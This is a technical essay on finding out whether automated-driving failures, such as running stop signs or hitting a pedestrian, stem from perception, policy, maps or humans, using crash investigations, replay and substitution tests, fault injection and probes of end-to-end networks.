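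NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) includes a timeline that the US accident investigators built from the car's recorded data. They found that the data on the car's motion agreed with the records from Volvo's own control modules. The modules alone would not have been enough, because they saved between 8 and 15 seconds around the impact, while a comfortable stop from 45 mph takes about 8.5 seconds, and they recorded nothing about what Uber's software had perceived.

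A woman walked across the road from left to right, into the path of a car going about 45 mph. The table shows how the software described her. The distances are estimates based on the recorded speeds.

| Seconds before impact | Distance | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 108 m | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | 100 m | Other (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 80 m | Vehicle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
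| 3.8 to 2.7 | 74 to 52 m | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 50 m | Bicycle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 28 m | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | 22 m | Bicycle | In the car's way |

Radar detected her with more than 100 metres to go, and the system tracked her until the crash, so the first failure was in labelling her, not detecting her. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that whenever the software changed an object's label, it stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. After each change, it therefore ignored the evidence that she had been walking steadily across the road. The software treated anything labelled "other" as stationary, and it expected vehicles and bicycles to travel along their lane. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross away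 from a crosswalk, but only if it had labelled her a pedestrian continuously, and it never gave her that label.

This is a perception failure by the definition used here, because the scene estimate was wrong about what she was and where she was going until it was too late. Its estimate of her position was roughly right throughout, so an engineer who checked only whether the log contained an object at her location would have concluded that perception had worked and blamed the planner.

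Later stages could still have prevented the collision, though barely, if the software had predicted her path correctly 2.5 seconds before impact. The car was then about 48 metres away, but the software had labelled her a bicycle and predicted that she would travel along the next lane. Uber had capped automatic braking at 7 metres per second squared and its rate of increase at 5 metres per second cubed, so full braking took 1.4 seconds to reach. Within those limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop from 45 mph. By 1.2 seconds before impact, when the software finally placed her in the car's path, the car was 22 metres away and could no longer stop in time.

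The car could still have slowed down, but the policy prevented that. When the software detected an emergency, it held back braking for one second, a step Uber called action suppression. This gave the software time to check the hazard and the human operator time to take over. Uber had added the delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently when there was no danger. After that second, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if this could prevent the collision entirely. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and began to slow gently, as it did here 0.2 seconds before impact. The car hit her at about 39 mph.

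If the car had begun to brake immediately, 1.2 seconds before impact, it would still have hit her at roughly 30 to 35 mph within Uber's limits, because the braking built up so slowly. Uber later raised the build-up limit to 20 metres per second cubed, which would have reduced the impact speed to the low 20s. The one-second delay was a policy failure, and the limit on how fast braking could build up made it worse.

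The last safeguard was the operator, who was looking down towards her phone from about 6 seconds before impact until 1 second before. NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity, and named her distraction as the probable cause. NTSB was investigating why the collision happened, including everyone's part in it, but an engineer who wants to repair the software still has to deal with the labels, the discarded history and the suppressed braking.

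Slowing is evidence that the car recognised a stop sign only if its plan contains a stop at the line. A car may also slow for a bend or for traffic and then drive past the sign without stopping. In the pedestrian crash, the car had slowed by about 1 mph by 1.5 seconds before impact, but it was slowing for a right turn on its planned route, not for the pedestrian.

So is "failed to detect a pedestrian" a fair description? It is true in a narrow sense, since the software never labelled her as one. But Wang and colleagues use the crash to argue for better night images from cameras, and a reader will naturally take it to mean that darkness hid her. There is something to this. In the recordings from the car's forward camera, she becomes visible only about 2 seconds before impact, when the car was less than 40 metres away and already too close to stop within its limits. A car that relied on that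 camera alone might well have failed in just the way the paper implies. (The recordings may exaggerate the darkness. Investigators who visited the site at the same hour found visibility considerably better than in the dashcam video.)

This car also had radar and lidar, which detected her about 3 seconds earlier. After the crash, Uber ran the recorded sensor data through its software from September 2018, which kept an object's history when its label changed. According to the NTSB, Uber found that the new version recognised a pedestrian at about 88 metres and began to brake more than 4 seconds before the original time of impact. The original sensor data, including the dark images, therefore contained enough information for a timely response. Uber had also made other changes to the software, so the rerun doesn't show which change mattered most. A better camera image might also have made the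 labels more stable. But it is more accurate to say that the car detected her early, never correctly identified her, predicted her path wrongly and then withheld braking.

### Cars that saw enough to stop

None of the remaining cases is known to have happened in the dark, but they are still useful for understanding a night-time failure because they show how often the policy, the map or a person can be at fault when people first suspect the camera.

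NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), which opened investigation PE25012, describes six crashes in which a Tesla entered a junction against a red light. Four caused injuries. In at least some of the incidents, the car seems to have stopped completely and then moved off while the light was still red.

A car that stopped at a red light and then drove through it had probably responded to the signal, although it might only have stopped behind another car. The scene estimate may then have changed to green, because the camera misread the lamp or because the software matched the car to a signal for another lane. Or the estimate may have stayed red while the policy responded to something else, such as traffic moving off alongside. NHTSA's timeline would distinguish these two explanations by showing whether the perceived colour changed before the car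 moved.

Several of the incidents happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA understands that Tesla has since acted to fix the problem there. Repeated failures in one place suggest a local cause, such as an awkward signal layout or a wrong map entry. The policy could still be at fault, because a learned policy can make the same mistake every time in the same scene.

Tesla's rolling-stop recall of early 2022 is a clear case of a pure policy failure. An early version of FSD let the car roll slowly through some all-way stops if it detected no other road users nearby. Tesla's engineers had chosen this behaviour, and the recall removed it. The log of such a car would show the sign correctly detected at a good distance, then a planned speed at the line that was low but not zero. The minimum speed is therefore worth checking in any missed stop. A car that slows to nearly the same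 walking pace at sign after sign is probably following its policy, while one that passes at full speed probably isn't.

In other cases, the dispute is about who was driving. After a taxi's dashcam filmed one of Uber's test cars running a red light in San Francisco in December 2016, Uber blamed human error and suspended the person at the wheel. CNET's *Report contradicts Uber's explanation of robocar red light slip* (2017) reports that the New York Times later blamed the self-driving system, citing two unnamed employees and internal documents. According to the newspaper, Uber's mapping programs had failed to recognise six traffic lights in the area. This account is second-hand, and "mapping programs" could mean a missing map entry, a failure to match the camera image to the map, or both. Still, a record of whether the system was engaged would have quickly settled who was driving, which is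 a good reason for NHTSA to list it first.

### A wrong answer from a person

US drivers must stop for a school bus while its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is extended. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a Waymo car that stopped for such a bus in Atlanta in September 2025 but did not wait. The car had come out of a side street, and after stopping it drove around the front of the bus and along its other side, near children who were getting off. NHTSA thought earlier incidents of the same kind were very likely, given how many miles Waymo's cars were driving.

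The most informative case occurred in Austin on 12 January 2026, when the remote assistant answered "No" to the car's query about active signals. According to NTSB, it happened at about 7:55 a.m., in daylight and clear weather. The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out, and the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for it. Four other vehicles had passed the bus by the time the assistant, who was in Michigan, answered. The query suggests that the car's software had at least identified active signals as a possibility.

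The first error in the public record is therefore the remote human's answer. Perception may have contributed, since a system with higher confidence would not have needed to send the question. The log could show how high the software's confidence was beforehand, and whether the answer replaced the software's own estimate or was combined with it. The stop arms were still out when the car drove past. If the cameras detected them then, a rule that a remote answer can't override a clearly visible stop arm might have prevented the missed stop.

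A month earlier, Waymo had filed a recall of 3,067 cars to update their software. If the update changed only how the software judges a bus, it could hardly have prevented a wrong answer from a remote assistant. Wilson (2026) reports in *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* that the Austin school district counted 19 violations after the update. In reply to NHTSA's November 2026 inquiry into the recall, Waymo said it had received no citations for school bus violations since March. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the update fixed the problem, because citations depend on someone catching the car and school buses hardly run in the summer. A better measure would be the share of encounters with stopped buses in which the car remained stopped, with the remote assistant's role recorded for each.

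### What outsiders cannot determine

People outside the company usually have far less information. *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) describes a crash in Buena Vista Township, New Jersey, on 6 July 2025. A 2019 Tesla Model 3 failed to stop at a stop sign and hit a Honda Civic that was turning left, killing the Civic's 82-year-old driver. Police were called at about 6:57 p.m. The sun sets there at about 8:30 p.m. in early July, so the crash almost certainly happened in daylight, with the sun fairly low in the west.

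Local news reports didn't mention automation. But carmakers must tell NHTSA about crashes in which a driver-assistance system was engaged within 30 seconds of impact, and Tesla had filed a report on this crash. Tesla marked the system as "Verified Engaged" and stated that it held data from the car's event recorder and telematics. It redacted three fields, and the published record doesn't include the kind of timeline NHTSA requested in PE25012.

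An outsider can conclude that a Tesla ran a stop sign and that driver assistance was engaged at some point in the 30 seconds before. At 45 mph, a car covers about 600 metres in that time, so the system may not have been in control at the stop line. The driver may have taken over or pressed the accelerator. Lambert's headline refers to "Full Self-Driving/Autopilot", which leaves open which of the two was running. The difference matters because Tesla's more basic Autopilot modes don't stop for stop signs. If one of those was in use, the software may have worked as designed, and the driver may have expected more of it.

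Even if FSD was driving, the public record is consistent with the camera losing the sign in the low sun, perception recognising it too late, a map error, or the policy receiving the sign and driving on. The public record isn't enough to tell which of these happened, but Tesla's data might settle it within an afternoon.

Outsiders' counts of such crashes can also be incomplete because reports can arrive late. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) opened an audit of Tesla's reporting after the agency found numerous reports that Tesla had filed several months or more after the crashes.

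### Why the screen is weak evidence

People in the car often have another clue, the picture of the surroundings on the dashboard screen. This picture is a separate output of the software, and the policy doesn't take it as input. If the screen showed a stop sign and the car drove through it, the car may have detected the sign and failed to stop for it, but the picture alone doesn't prove that.

A program between the scene estimate and the screen usually decides what to draw. It may hide uncertain objects to avoid flicker, keep a sign on display for a moment after the detector has lost it, or draw a sign from the map that no camera has detected. In an end-to-end network, the display can differ even more from what the driving policy uses, because the parts that produce the picture and the driving path may use different internal information. A sign on the screen therefore shows that some part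 of the software had information about the sign, but doesn't establish that the policy had it.

An empty screen is even weaker evidence of what the software detected. In Tempe, the operator's tablet showed only the route and the car's movement along it, so the pedestrian didn't appear on it even though the software had been tracking her for more than 5 seconds. The tablet would therefore have seemed to support Wang and colleagues' incorrect claim that the car had failed to detect her.

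When the sign appears on the screen also matters. A sign that appears 40 metres before the line looks like a success to a passenger, but at 45 mph that is 51 metres too late for a comfortable stop. The display also lags behind the software by an amount that outsiders don't know, and at that speed the car travels 2 metres every tenth of a second.

In its letter to Tesla, NHTSA asks separately about what the system perceived, what it displayed, what it planned and how it displayed the plan. It also asks about conflicts between what the car indicates to the driver and what it plans to do. Some of the complaints behind PE25012 allege that the screen showed the wrong colour for a traffic light. A driver can't tell whether the policy also had the wrong colour or only the display was wrong.

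A recording of the screen is still worth keeping, especially if it also shows the road ahead. It shows when the sign appeared on the display, or when it should have but didn't, so whoever has the log knows exactly where to look.

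## Replaying the drive with one part corrected

A log shows the order of events, but not which event caused which. It may show that the detector first reported a stop sign 40 metres before the line and that the car then drove through. The car might have done the same if the report had come at 91 metres. To find out, an engineer has to rerun the approach with the earlier report put in and everything else unchanged. Researchers call this an intervention, which *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* (Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) defines as setting a variable to a chosen value in place of whatever would normally determine it. If the failure then disappears, that variable was a cause of it, though perhaps not the only one.

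A recording can help narrow the search even if nothing is rerun. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of language-model agents that diagnose faults in Volvo's driverless mining trucks from the recording, the source code and a brief fault report. In 10 of 12 past incidents, the agents' three highest-ranked explanations included the faulty file. Two experts then compared the explanations with the actual fix. One accepted at least one explanation in 9 incidents, while the other did so in only 4.

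*ACAV* (2024), another tool that works from recordings, had a similar difficulty with planners. When its developers planted known faults, it found 96 per cent of those in the prediction module, which forecasts how other road users will move, but only 83 per cent of those in the planning module. A planted planning fault often set off two or three closely related events at once, and the recording doesn't show which one caused the others.

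Language models can also suggest causes quickly. *Bug2Scenario* (2026) treats their suggestions only as candidates, because they may be incomplete or fit the fault label too closely. *CorrectAD* (2025) gives a model six camera views and the planned path, and uses it to classify the cause of a collision as the foreground, the background or the weather. These are all features of the scene, so the classification doesn't show whether the car missed a sign or detected it and drove on. Such suggestions are most useful for choosing which intervention to try first.

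### Correcting perception

A substitution test replays a failed approach with the output of one part of the stack replaced by the correct output. To test perception in a modular stack, an engineer would:

1. Rebuild the approach in a simulator from the log, starting well before the sign, with the same road, map, traffic and speed.
2. Run it about 20 times with nothing corrected. The car should drive through the sign, as it did on the road. If it usually stops, the simulator has not reproduced the fault and the test can't go on.
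3. Insert the sign's true type and position into the scene estimate from the required distance onwards (91 metres at 45 mph, with comfortable braking). For a traffic light, insert the true colour and the lane it governs.
4. Leave everything else alone, including any errors about other objects, and see whether the car stops at the line.

If the car now stops, correcting perception was enough to prevent the failure. If it still drives through, the policy failed to act on a sign it had received in time, though perception may also have missed the sign during the original drive.

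Researchers already make changes of this kind for other purposes. *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (2026) inserts one true object at a time into Autoware's planning modules and measures how far the planned path departs from the path planned for an empty junction. *Attention Is Not Relevance* (2026) removes one object at a time from a scene in the CARLA simulator to see how the driving changes. The planner in that study, PlanT 2.0, is a neural network, so the method doesn't require hand-written rules, but the planner must take a list of objects as input.

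### Correcting the policy

The reverse test keeps the recorded perception, including its gaps and delays, and replaces the car's policy with a reference policy known to obey stop signs. In the earlier example of a sign first reported at 55 metres, the car needed to brake at 4.5 metres per second squared, but its policy never braked harder than 3. A reference policy that can brake at 5 will stop. The car would also have stopped if perception had reported the sign at 91 metres.

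The result depends heavily on what the reference policy is allowed to do. A policy that crawls along every dark road or brakes hard at every faint shape would fix nearly all failures. The engineer should therefore choose the policy before looking at the results and check that it drives normally by day, doesn't stop where there is no sign, and keeps to the original speed until the sign appears in the scene estimate. *ROCAS* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2024) imposes a similar condition in its root-cause tool. A software change counts only if the car behaves almost as it originally did until shortly before the accident, because otherwise the tool could "prevent" every accident by keeping the car parked.

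### Why the simulated car has to slow down

The simplest replay, called open-loop, feeds the log to the policy and records its commands, but those commands don't change the car's recorded motion. This makes the results misleading for braking. Suppose the policy receives the sign at 91 metres and commands gentle braking. The recorded car doesn't slow down, so two seconds later it is 51 metres from the line, still at 45 mph, and needs to brake at 4 metres per second squared. After another second, it needs to brake at 6.6 metres per second squared. An engineer who looked only at the last second might conclude that the policy brakes far too late, although the car would have stopped comfortably if the first command had taken effect.

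In a closed-loop replay, the simulator carries out each command, moves the car and calculates what the car would sense from its new position. Braking, like slow traffic, also gives the perception system more frames. A braking car gets nearly twice as many over the last 91 metres as a car travelling at a steady 45 mph.

This complicates the reverse test, because the perception output was recorded from a car that never slowed down. The output can be replayed by distance instead of time, so that a simulated car 50 metres from the line receives whatever perception reported at 50 metres. This gives the policy slightly worse input than it would get in a real drive, since a slower car would have had more frames and less blur. A more accurate test runs the real detector on newly simulated images.

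*Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) compares perception pipelines in closed loop by connecting them to the same braking controller and driving 155 simulated routes three times with each. A separate program sets the steering and target speed without any information about other road users, so differences in braking come from perception. The study counts how often the car failed to brake when it should have and how often it braked hard needlessly. The study's proposed pipeline decides where to look by testing how the planner would react to hypothetical objects. It had the fewest failures of both kinds, although its lead in missed braking was statistically clear over only some of the alternatives.

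### One hundred failures

Suppose engineers put 100 night-time failures through both tests. Correcting perception alone makes the car stop in 70 of them, and correcting the policy alone in 25. Ten failures appear in both counts because either correction repairs them. The remaining 15 need both. These figures are invented, but each group corresponds to a plausible fault in a car travelling at 45 mph:

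| What makes the car stop | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Only correcting perception | 60 | Perception reports the sign at 25 m, too late for any policy to stop |
| Only correcting the policy | 15 | Perception reports the sign at 95 m, but the policy brakes only for a car ahead |
| Correcting either one | 10 | Perception reports the sign at 55 m, and the policy never brakes harder than 3 m/s² |
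| Correcting both together | 15 | Perception reports the sign at 25 m, and the policy brakes only for a car ahead |

A manager may reasonably ask what share of the failures is perception's fault. There are at least four defensible answers:

| Way of counting | Perception | Policy | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures that only this correction repairs | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| Failures that this correction repairs by itself | 70 | 25 | 95 |
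| Failures that remain if engineers correct only the other part | 75 | 30 | 105 |
| Failures in which this correction can play any part | 85 | 40 | 125 |

None of the sums is 100, because the 10 failures that either correction repairs and the 15 that need both don't belong to one part alone. The Shapley value, a formula from game theory, makes the total 100 by averaging what each correction adds over every order in which engineers could make them. Correcting perception repairs 70 failures if it comes first and 75 if it comes second, so its value is 72.5, which leaves 27.5 for the policy. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), a tool for tracing failures in software agents, uses this method when causes interact. The method divides each of the 25 shared failures equally between perception and the policy by convention, not because the tests showed an equal split.

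Yaacov and colleagues use a different convention, the degree of responsibility. To find a part's responsibility for a failure, take the smallest set of changes that includes that part and prevents the failure, but would not prevent it if any change were left out. The part's responsibility is one divided by the number of changes in that set. Both parts get full responsibility for each of the 10 failures that either correction repairs, and half for each of the 15 that need both. The totals are 77.5 for perception and 32.5 for the policy, which add up to 110.

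Engineers usually don't need to know each component's share of the failures, because they only have to decide which repair to make next. Here, they should start with perception unless it is far more expensive to repair. Correcting the policy would then repair all 30 remaining failures, compared with 25 if it were corrected first. A team that tries each correction separately and discards any that doesn't help will never repair the 15 failures that need both.

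### What published tests have found

The closest published work to a substitution test is *MoDitector*, by Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025). They searched for simulated collisions in which only one module of Pylot, an open-source driving stack, had made an error in the final half-second. They then reran each collision, replacing that module's output with correct output from its first error in that half-second onwards. This prevented 89 per cent of the collisions they had attributed to perception, 89 per cent of those attributed to prediction, and all of those attributed to planning or control.

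The perfect score for planning means little, because the "correct" plan was to brake immediately. A car that brakes at the first sign of trouble avoids most collisions, whatever caused them. The figure for perception is more informative. When correct perception didn't prevent a collision, the later modules may have made a bad decision, as the authors suggest, or the correction may have come too late. A car at 45 mph travels only 10 metres in half a second, so a test for missed stop signs would have to correct perception throughout the approach. It would also need another definition of failure, since this study counted only collisions and a car that ran a stop sign at an empty junction would have passed.

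The study also suggests that shared failures are common. When Wang, Cheng and colleagues ran two existing test generators on the same stack, 47 of the 98 failures from one and 190 of the 265 from the other were not attributed to a single faulty module. Typically, several modules had made errors before the collision. The 89 per cent applies only to the remaining single-module failures. The researchers add that correcting one module might also have prevented some of the excluded failures, which would put those in the "either" group or show that one of the errors was harmless.

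*Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019) describes what sounds like a failure shared by perception and planning in Openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. In simulated crashes, the vision system was uncertain, the planner made poor use of that uncertainty, and the car accelerated into the vehicle ahead. Neither part failed catastrophically, and the paper concludes that testing them separately could not have revealed the problem.

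Feng and colleagues' tool replays an accident and finds the smallest change to the scene that prevents it. It then restores the scene and finds the smallest change to the software's settings that prevents the accident. They tried it on 144 simulated accidents of 12 types, involving Apollo and a research stack called LAV. In one type, LAV stopped suddenly on a roundabout because a red truck looked a little like a red light. Its network gave a braking probability of about 0.2, and the software braked at anything above 0.1. Either removing the truck or raising the threshold prevented the stop. Although this was a false stop rather than a missed one, it shows how a weak detection and a badly chosen threshold can both be causes of the same failure.

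Apollo has 1,114 settings, so the tool first compares the messages between modules in the accident with those in an accident-free run, then searches only the settings of the module that deviated first. This cut the search by about 86 per cent. Without this comparison, 12 hours of searching found nothing. The tool found a responsible setting for 10 of the 12 types. In the other two, the software lacked a necessary feature, so changing the settings could not help.

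A change that prevents an accident in replay may still be a bad repair. In another type of accident, LAV braked for a traffic light that didn't apply to it, and the tool's repair was to raise the braking threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. A car with that setting might well drive through red lights that do apply to it. Feng and colleagues tested their changes on 200 further cases and found higher success rates, but those cases were slight variations on the original accidents. They describe the tool as an aid for tuning settings, not a way to fix them.

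Planners also fail when perception is perfect. In *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024) gave a correct description of the scene to four automated driving programs: Apollo, Autoware and the autopilots of the CARLA and LGSVL simulators. Every test had at least one safe course of action, but the programs still had accidents and broke traffic rules. Planners can also be too cautious. In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) found nine previously unknown faults in three planners from Apollo and Autoware, including one that could make a car stop permanently because of cardboard boxes that were entirely off the road. Both studies searched for difficult cases, so they don't show how often planners fail in ordinary driving, but they do show that an engineer can't assume the policy works just because it is simpler to inspect.

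### Changing the sign instead of the software

A tester without access to the software can correct the physical scene. On a closed road at night, the tester replaces a worn sign with a new retroreflective one, or floodlights the worn sign, and leaves everything else dark. The car, its speed and the empty road stay the same.

A new sign is usually a better choice than a floodlight, because the car's own headlamps still provide the light. By the earlier estimates, a new sign in common "high intensity" sheeting is about eight times as bright at 91 metres as one at the US minimum. A floodlight can make the sign brighter still, but it needs a shield to keep its beam off the stop line and the junction, because lighting them might help the car recognise where to stop. Too much light could also turn the sign white in the image.

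The tester should switch between the signs in random order, so that dew or a change in the weather doesn't affect one more than the other. If the car stops in nine of ten approaches to the new sign and one of ten to the worn sign, chance alone would produce so large a difference only about once in a thousand such experiments. The light from the sign was then a cause of the failures, but a better policy might also have prevented them. For example, a brighter sign may raise the detector's confidence from 40 to 60 per cent, past a threshold that was too strict.

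If the car also drives past the new sign, the next step is the earlier check for causes other than darkness, which is a daytime approach at the same speed with no traffic. A daytime run with the sign covered is also useful. If the car still stops, it is using the map, the painted line or some other cue, so its good daytime record is weak evidence that it can recognise signs.

### Adding night-time errors to a daytime drive

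Engineers can also take a daytime approach on which the car stopped and add the errors that perception makes at night, a form of fault injection (deliberately introducing faults to see how a system copes). They measure how often the detector misses signs at each distance on dark roads, how long the misses last and how late its reports arrive. They then apply the same pattern of errors to the daytime scene estimate. If the car now drives through the stop sign, the night-time errors are enough to cause the failure even with daytime traffic. If it still stops, either the measurements left out an important error or something else about the night matters, such as higher speed or having no car ahead to follow.

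*AVFI* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019), an early tool of this kind, corrupted a simulated car's inputs, delayed its outputs and counted traffic violations per kilometre. Later work showed that the choice of fault matters a great deal. *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that random faults led to no hazardous situations in either Apollo or Nvidia's DriveAV. Even with obstacles deleted from its input, DriveAV performed better than Apollo, partly because a separate module checked for free space ahead. An engineer who deletes a stop sign from the camera's detections should therefore check whether the policy can still get the sign from the map.

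Small perception errors may do little harm. Wang, Cheng and colleagues distorted the outlines of detected objects in 100 simulated drives that had gone well. Errors of up to 10 per cent caused failures in about 3 per cent of drives, and errors of up to 50 per cent caused failures in 19 per cent.

In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025) ran 18,356 simulations of a car crossing a junction with no traffic lights while five other vehicles had the right of way. In about half of the runs, they altered the information passed from perception to control. Hiding a vehicle multiplied the odds of a collision by 5.2, from a baseline of about 1 in 100. A delay of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds, while a delay of 0.29 seconds had no clear effect. Faults with a 1 or 5 per cent chance of occurring made no clear difference, but those with a 50 per cent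 chance multiplied the odds by 8.5. Faults that lasted the whole run were worse than intermittent ones.

The exact figures won't apply to stop signs. The study used one junction and a simplified controller, and tampering with the third vehicle lowered the odds of a collision to about a quarter of the baseline. The general pattern is more useful. It suggests that a car can tolerate brief misses and short delays but not long ones, so injected misses have to match those on real roads in duration as well as average rate.

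A perception error model can supply that pattern. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) proposed using such models in simulators, in place of real sensors and perception software. Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, give a general definition:

$$\text{PEM}(W) \approx \tilde{W} = W + E$$

Here $W$ is the true scene, $\tilde{W}$ is the scene as perceived, and $E$ is the error. The model takes the true scene from the simulator, adds realistic errors and passes the result to the policy, without needing simulated images.

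To fit their models, Piazzoni and colleagues ran Apollo's perception software on nuScenes, a public set of 1,000 recorded drives of 20 seconds each, and compared its output with the human-checked labels. For each zone around the car and each level of occlusion, they estimated how likely a detected object is to stay detected in the next frame, and how likely a missed one is to stay missed. These probabilities determine how long a miss lasts. Suppose a detector finds a sign in half of all frames. If each frame is independent, the chance of missing the sign in ten frames in a row is about 1 in 1,000. If each frame instead has a 95 per cent chance of repeating the previous result, the chance is about 1 in 3, even though the average detection rate is the same.

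They then tested models of three sensor setups on a pedestrian stepping into the road, a slow vehicle ahead, and both together, with 500 runs for each combination of setup and scenario. With the camera-only model, the car came within a metre of the obstacle in 99 per cent of runs with the pedestrian, 62 per cent with the slow vehicle and 59 per cent with both. With lidar, alone or combined with the other sensors, it never did. Comparing detection rates would not have revealed the problem, because the camera model detected the lone pedestrian about as often as the others did. But it placed the pedestrian so inaccurately that the car didn't anticipate the collision.

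A model for stop signs at night would need its own data, with separate estimates for distance, headlamps and the condition of the sign. It would also need more frequent labels than nuScenes has. Those are half a second apart, and a car at 45 mph travels 10 metres in that time.

### When the replay itself misleads

A policy tuned on noisy estimates may never have received a perfect one. In ordinary driving, the perception system might detect a sign only intermittently at 120 metres and settle at 80 per cent confidence by 90 metres. In the substitution test, the sign appears at 91 metres with full confidence and in exactly the right position. A learned policy might react oddly to that, and the engineer would then blame the policy for a failure that would not have happened with good, ordinary perception.

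To check whether the substitution itself causes failures, the engineer can insert equally perfect estimates of the sign into daytime approaches on which the car stopped. If the car now drives through, the substitution is at fault. The engineer can also make a smaller change by replacing the night-time estimates of the sign with those from a successful daytime approach, including their usual noise. If the car then stops, daytime-quality perception would have been enough, and that is a more realistic goal for a repair than perfect perception.

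The other common worry is that a simulator can't reproduce the fault, but how much this matters depends on which part the engineer corrects. If the engineer supplies a correct scene estimate, the test bypasses the camera and the detector, so the simulated night doesn't have to look real. The simulator only has to get the car's motion, the traffic and the policy's other inputs right. Keeping the faulty perception and correcting the policy is harder, because the engineer has to predict what the real detector would have reported at positions and speeds the car never reached.

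Error models avoid simulated images in that case too. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) cites an argument, from a study of automatic emergency braking, that photorealism may not be essential as long as the errors have the right distribution. That is plausible, but someone has to show that the distribution is right. Piazzoni and colleagues call a model valid only if the car behaves with it much as it would with the real perception system. They note that properly validating a model fitted to real data would require physical tests. A model fitted to past misses also can't reveal a new kind of miss.

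The uncorrected rerun in step 2 above remains the best safeguard. If the car drives through in 19 of 20 uncorrected runs and stops in 19 of 20 corrected ones, the correction clearly matters. If the original failure recurs in only 6 of 20 uncorrected runs, the simulator is missing something important, and an engineer would do better to test the real car with a new sign on a closed road.

An end-to-end network has no scene estimate to correct, so the software tests don't work on it as described. Feng and colleagues say their tool could identify the object that triggered such a network's accident, but not the part of the software responsible. The tester can still change the real sign or edit it in the camera images. To correct only the network's representation of the sign, the tester first has to find where, if anywhere, the network's internal activity represents stop signs.

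## Finding out what an end-to-end driving network has seen

An end-to-end network passes camera images through dozens of layers. Each layer turns one long list of numbers into another, and the last layer produces a driving path. To find out whether the network missed a sign, an engineer has to check whether its internal activity contained information about the sign by the time the car reached the required distance and, if so, whether that information affected the path.

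Engineers can train the network to report signs as an extra output, train a probe to detect signs from its internal activity, edit the sign in the camera image, or change the internal activity directly. The first two methods can show that the network had information about the sign, but only the last two can show that this information affected its driving.

### Extra outputs

A developer can add a small branch to the network, label the signs in the training images, and train the network to detect signs as well as drive. *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* describes two networks for the CARLA simulator, ReasonNet and InterFuser, that output the colour of the traffic light, whether the car is at a junction and whether a stop sign is ahead. On a public CARLA leaderboard, both had 0.00 stop-sign violations per kilometre, but ReasonNet ran 0.08 red lights per kilometre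 and InterFuser ran 0.22.

In *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave several existing planners an extra output for the position and type of signs and traffic lights. They tested two of these planners, VAD and DriveTransformer, on Bench2Drive, a set of short CARLA routes that each test one situation. With the new output and added information about how the lanes connect, VAD's driving score rose from 42.3 to 56.4 and DriveTransformer's from 63.5 to 68.3. On a benchmark built from real drives, the new output raised a third planner's score from 25.1 to 28.9. The score reached only 26.2 when the output gave the position of each sign or light but not its type, so most of the gain came from the type.

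A correct report doesn't prove that the planned path depends on it. Like the picture on a dashboard screen, the report may come from a side branch that the planning layers never use. Zhang and colleagues fed their reports into the planner, then deleted some of the reported signs and lights or added false ones. The driving score fell gradually, so the planner was using the reports.

The range of the output matters too. On the benchmark of real drives, the training labels covered only the first 32 metres ahead of the car. With a half-second delay and comfortable braking, a car can stop within that distance only if it is travelling at about 26 mph or less. Even if the output works perfectly at that range, it doesn't show whether the network can recognise a sign at 91 metres.

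Training the network to report signs through an added output also changes the network. It probably encodes signs better afterward, so it may detect a sign that the original missed. To diagnose the original, an engineer has to leave it unchanged and train only the added branch, which is then called a probe.

### Probes

The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies each number in one layer by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

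$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here $h$ is the layer's activity, $w$ and $b$ are the parameters the probe learns, and $\sigma$ converts the total to a value between 0 and 1. The engineer trains the probe on approaches with and without a stop sign, then tests it on approaches not used in training. Repeating this at different distances gives something close to a recognition distance for a network that doesn't output sign detections.

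In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) probed six small vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. They made sets of CARLA images that were identical except for one detail, such as whether an object was present. Probes could read an object's presence from the middle layers of the image encoder through to the model's last layer, but its orientation was much harder to read. Readability also fell quickly as the object's distance increased. Sometimes a probe could read the right answer from the model's activity even though the model answered wrongly. The researchers call this a "cognitive failure", and they call it a "perceptual failure" when the probe can't read the answer either. This distinction is close to the one between policy and perception failures, although these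 models were answering questions, not driving.

A probe is a trained classifier, so it can learn a computation that the network never performed. One control is to train the same kind of probe on the network's raw input. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, for driving policies that receive lists of vehicles and map data instead of images. They trained probes to predict where nearby vehicles would go, and counted only the improvement over a probe on the raw input. An engineer can also probe an untrained copy of the network with random weights. If that probe does just as well, training the network has added nothing that the probe can detect.

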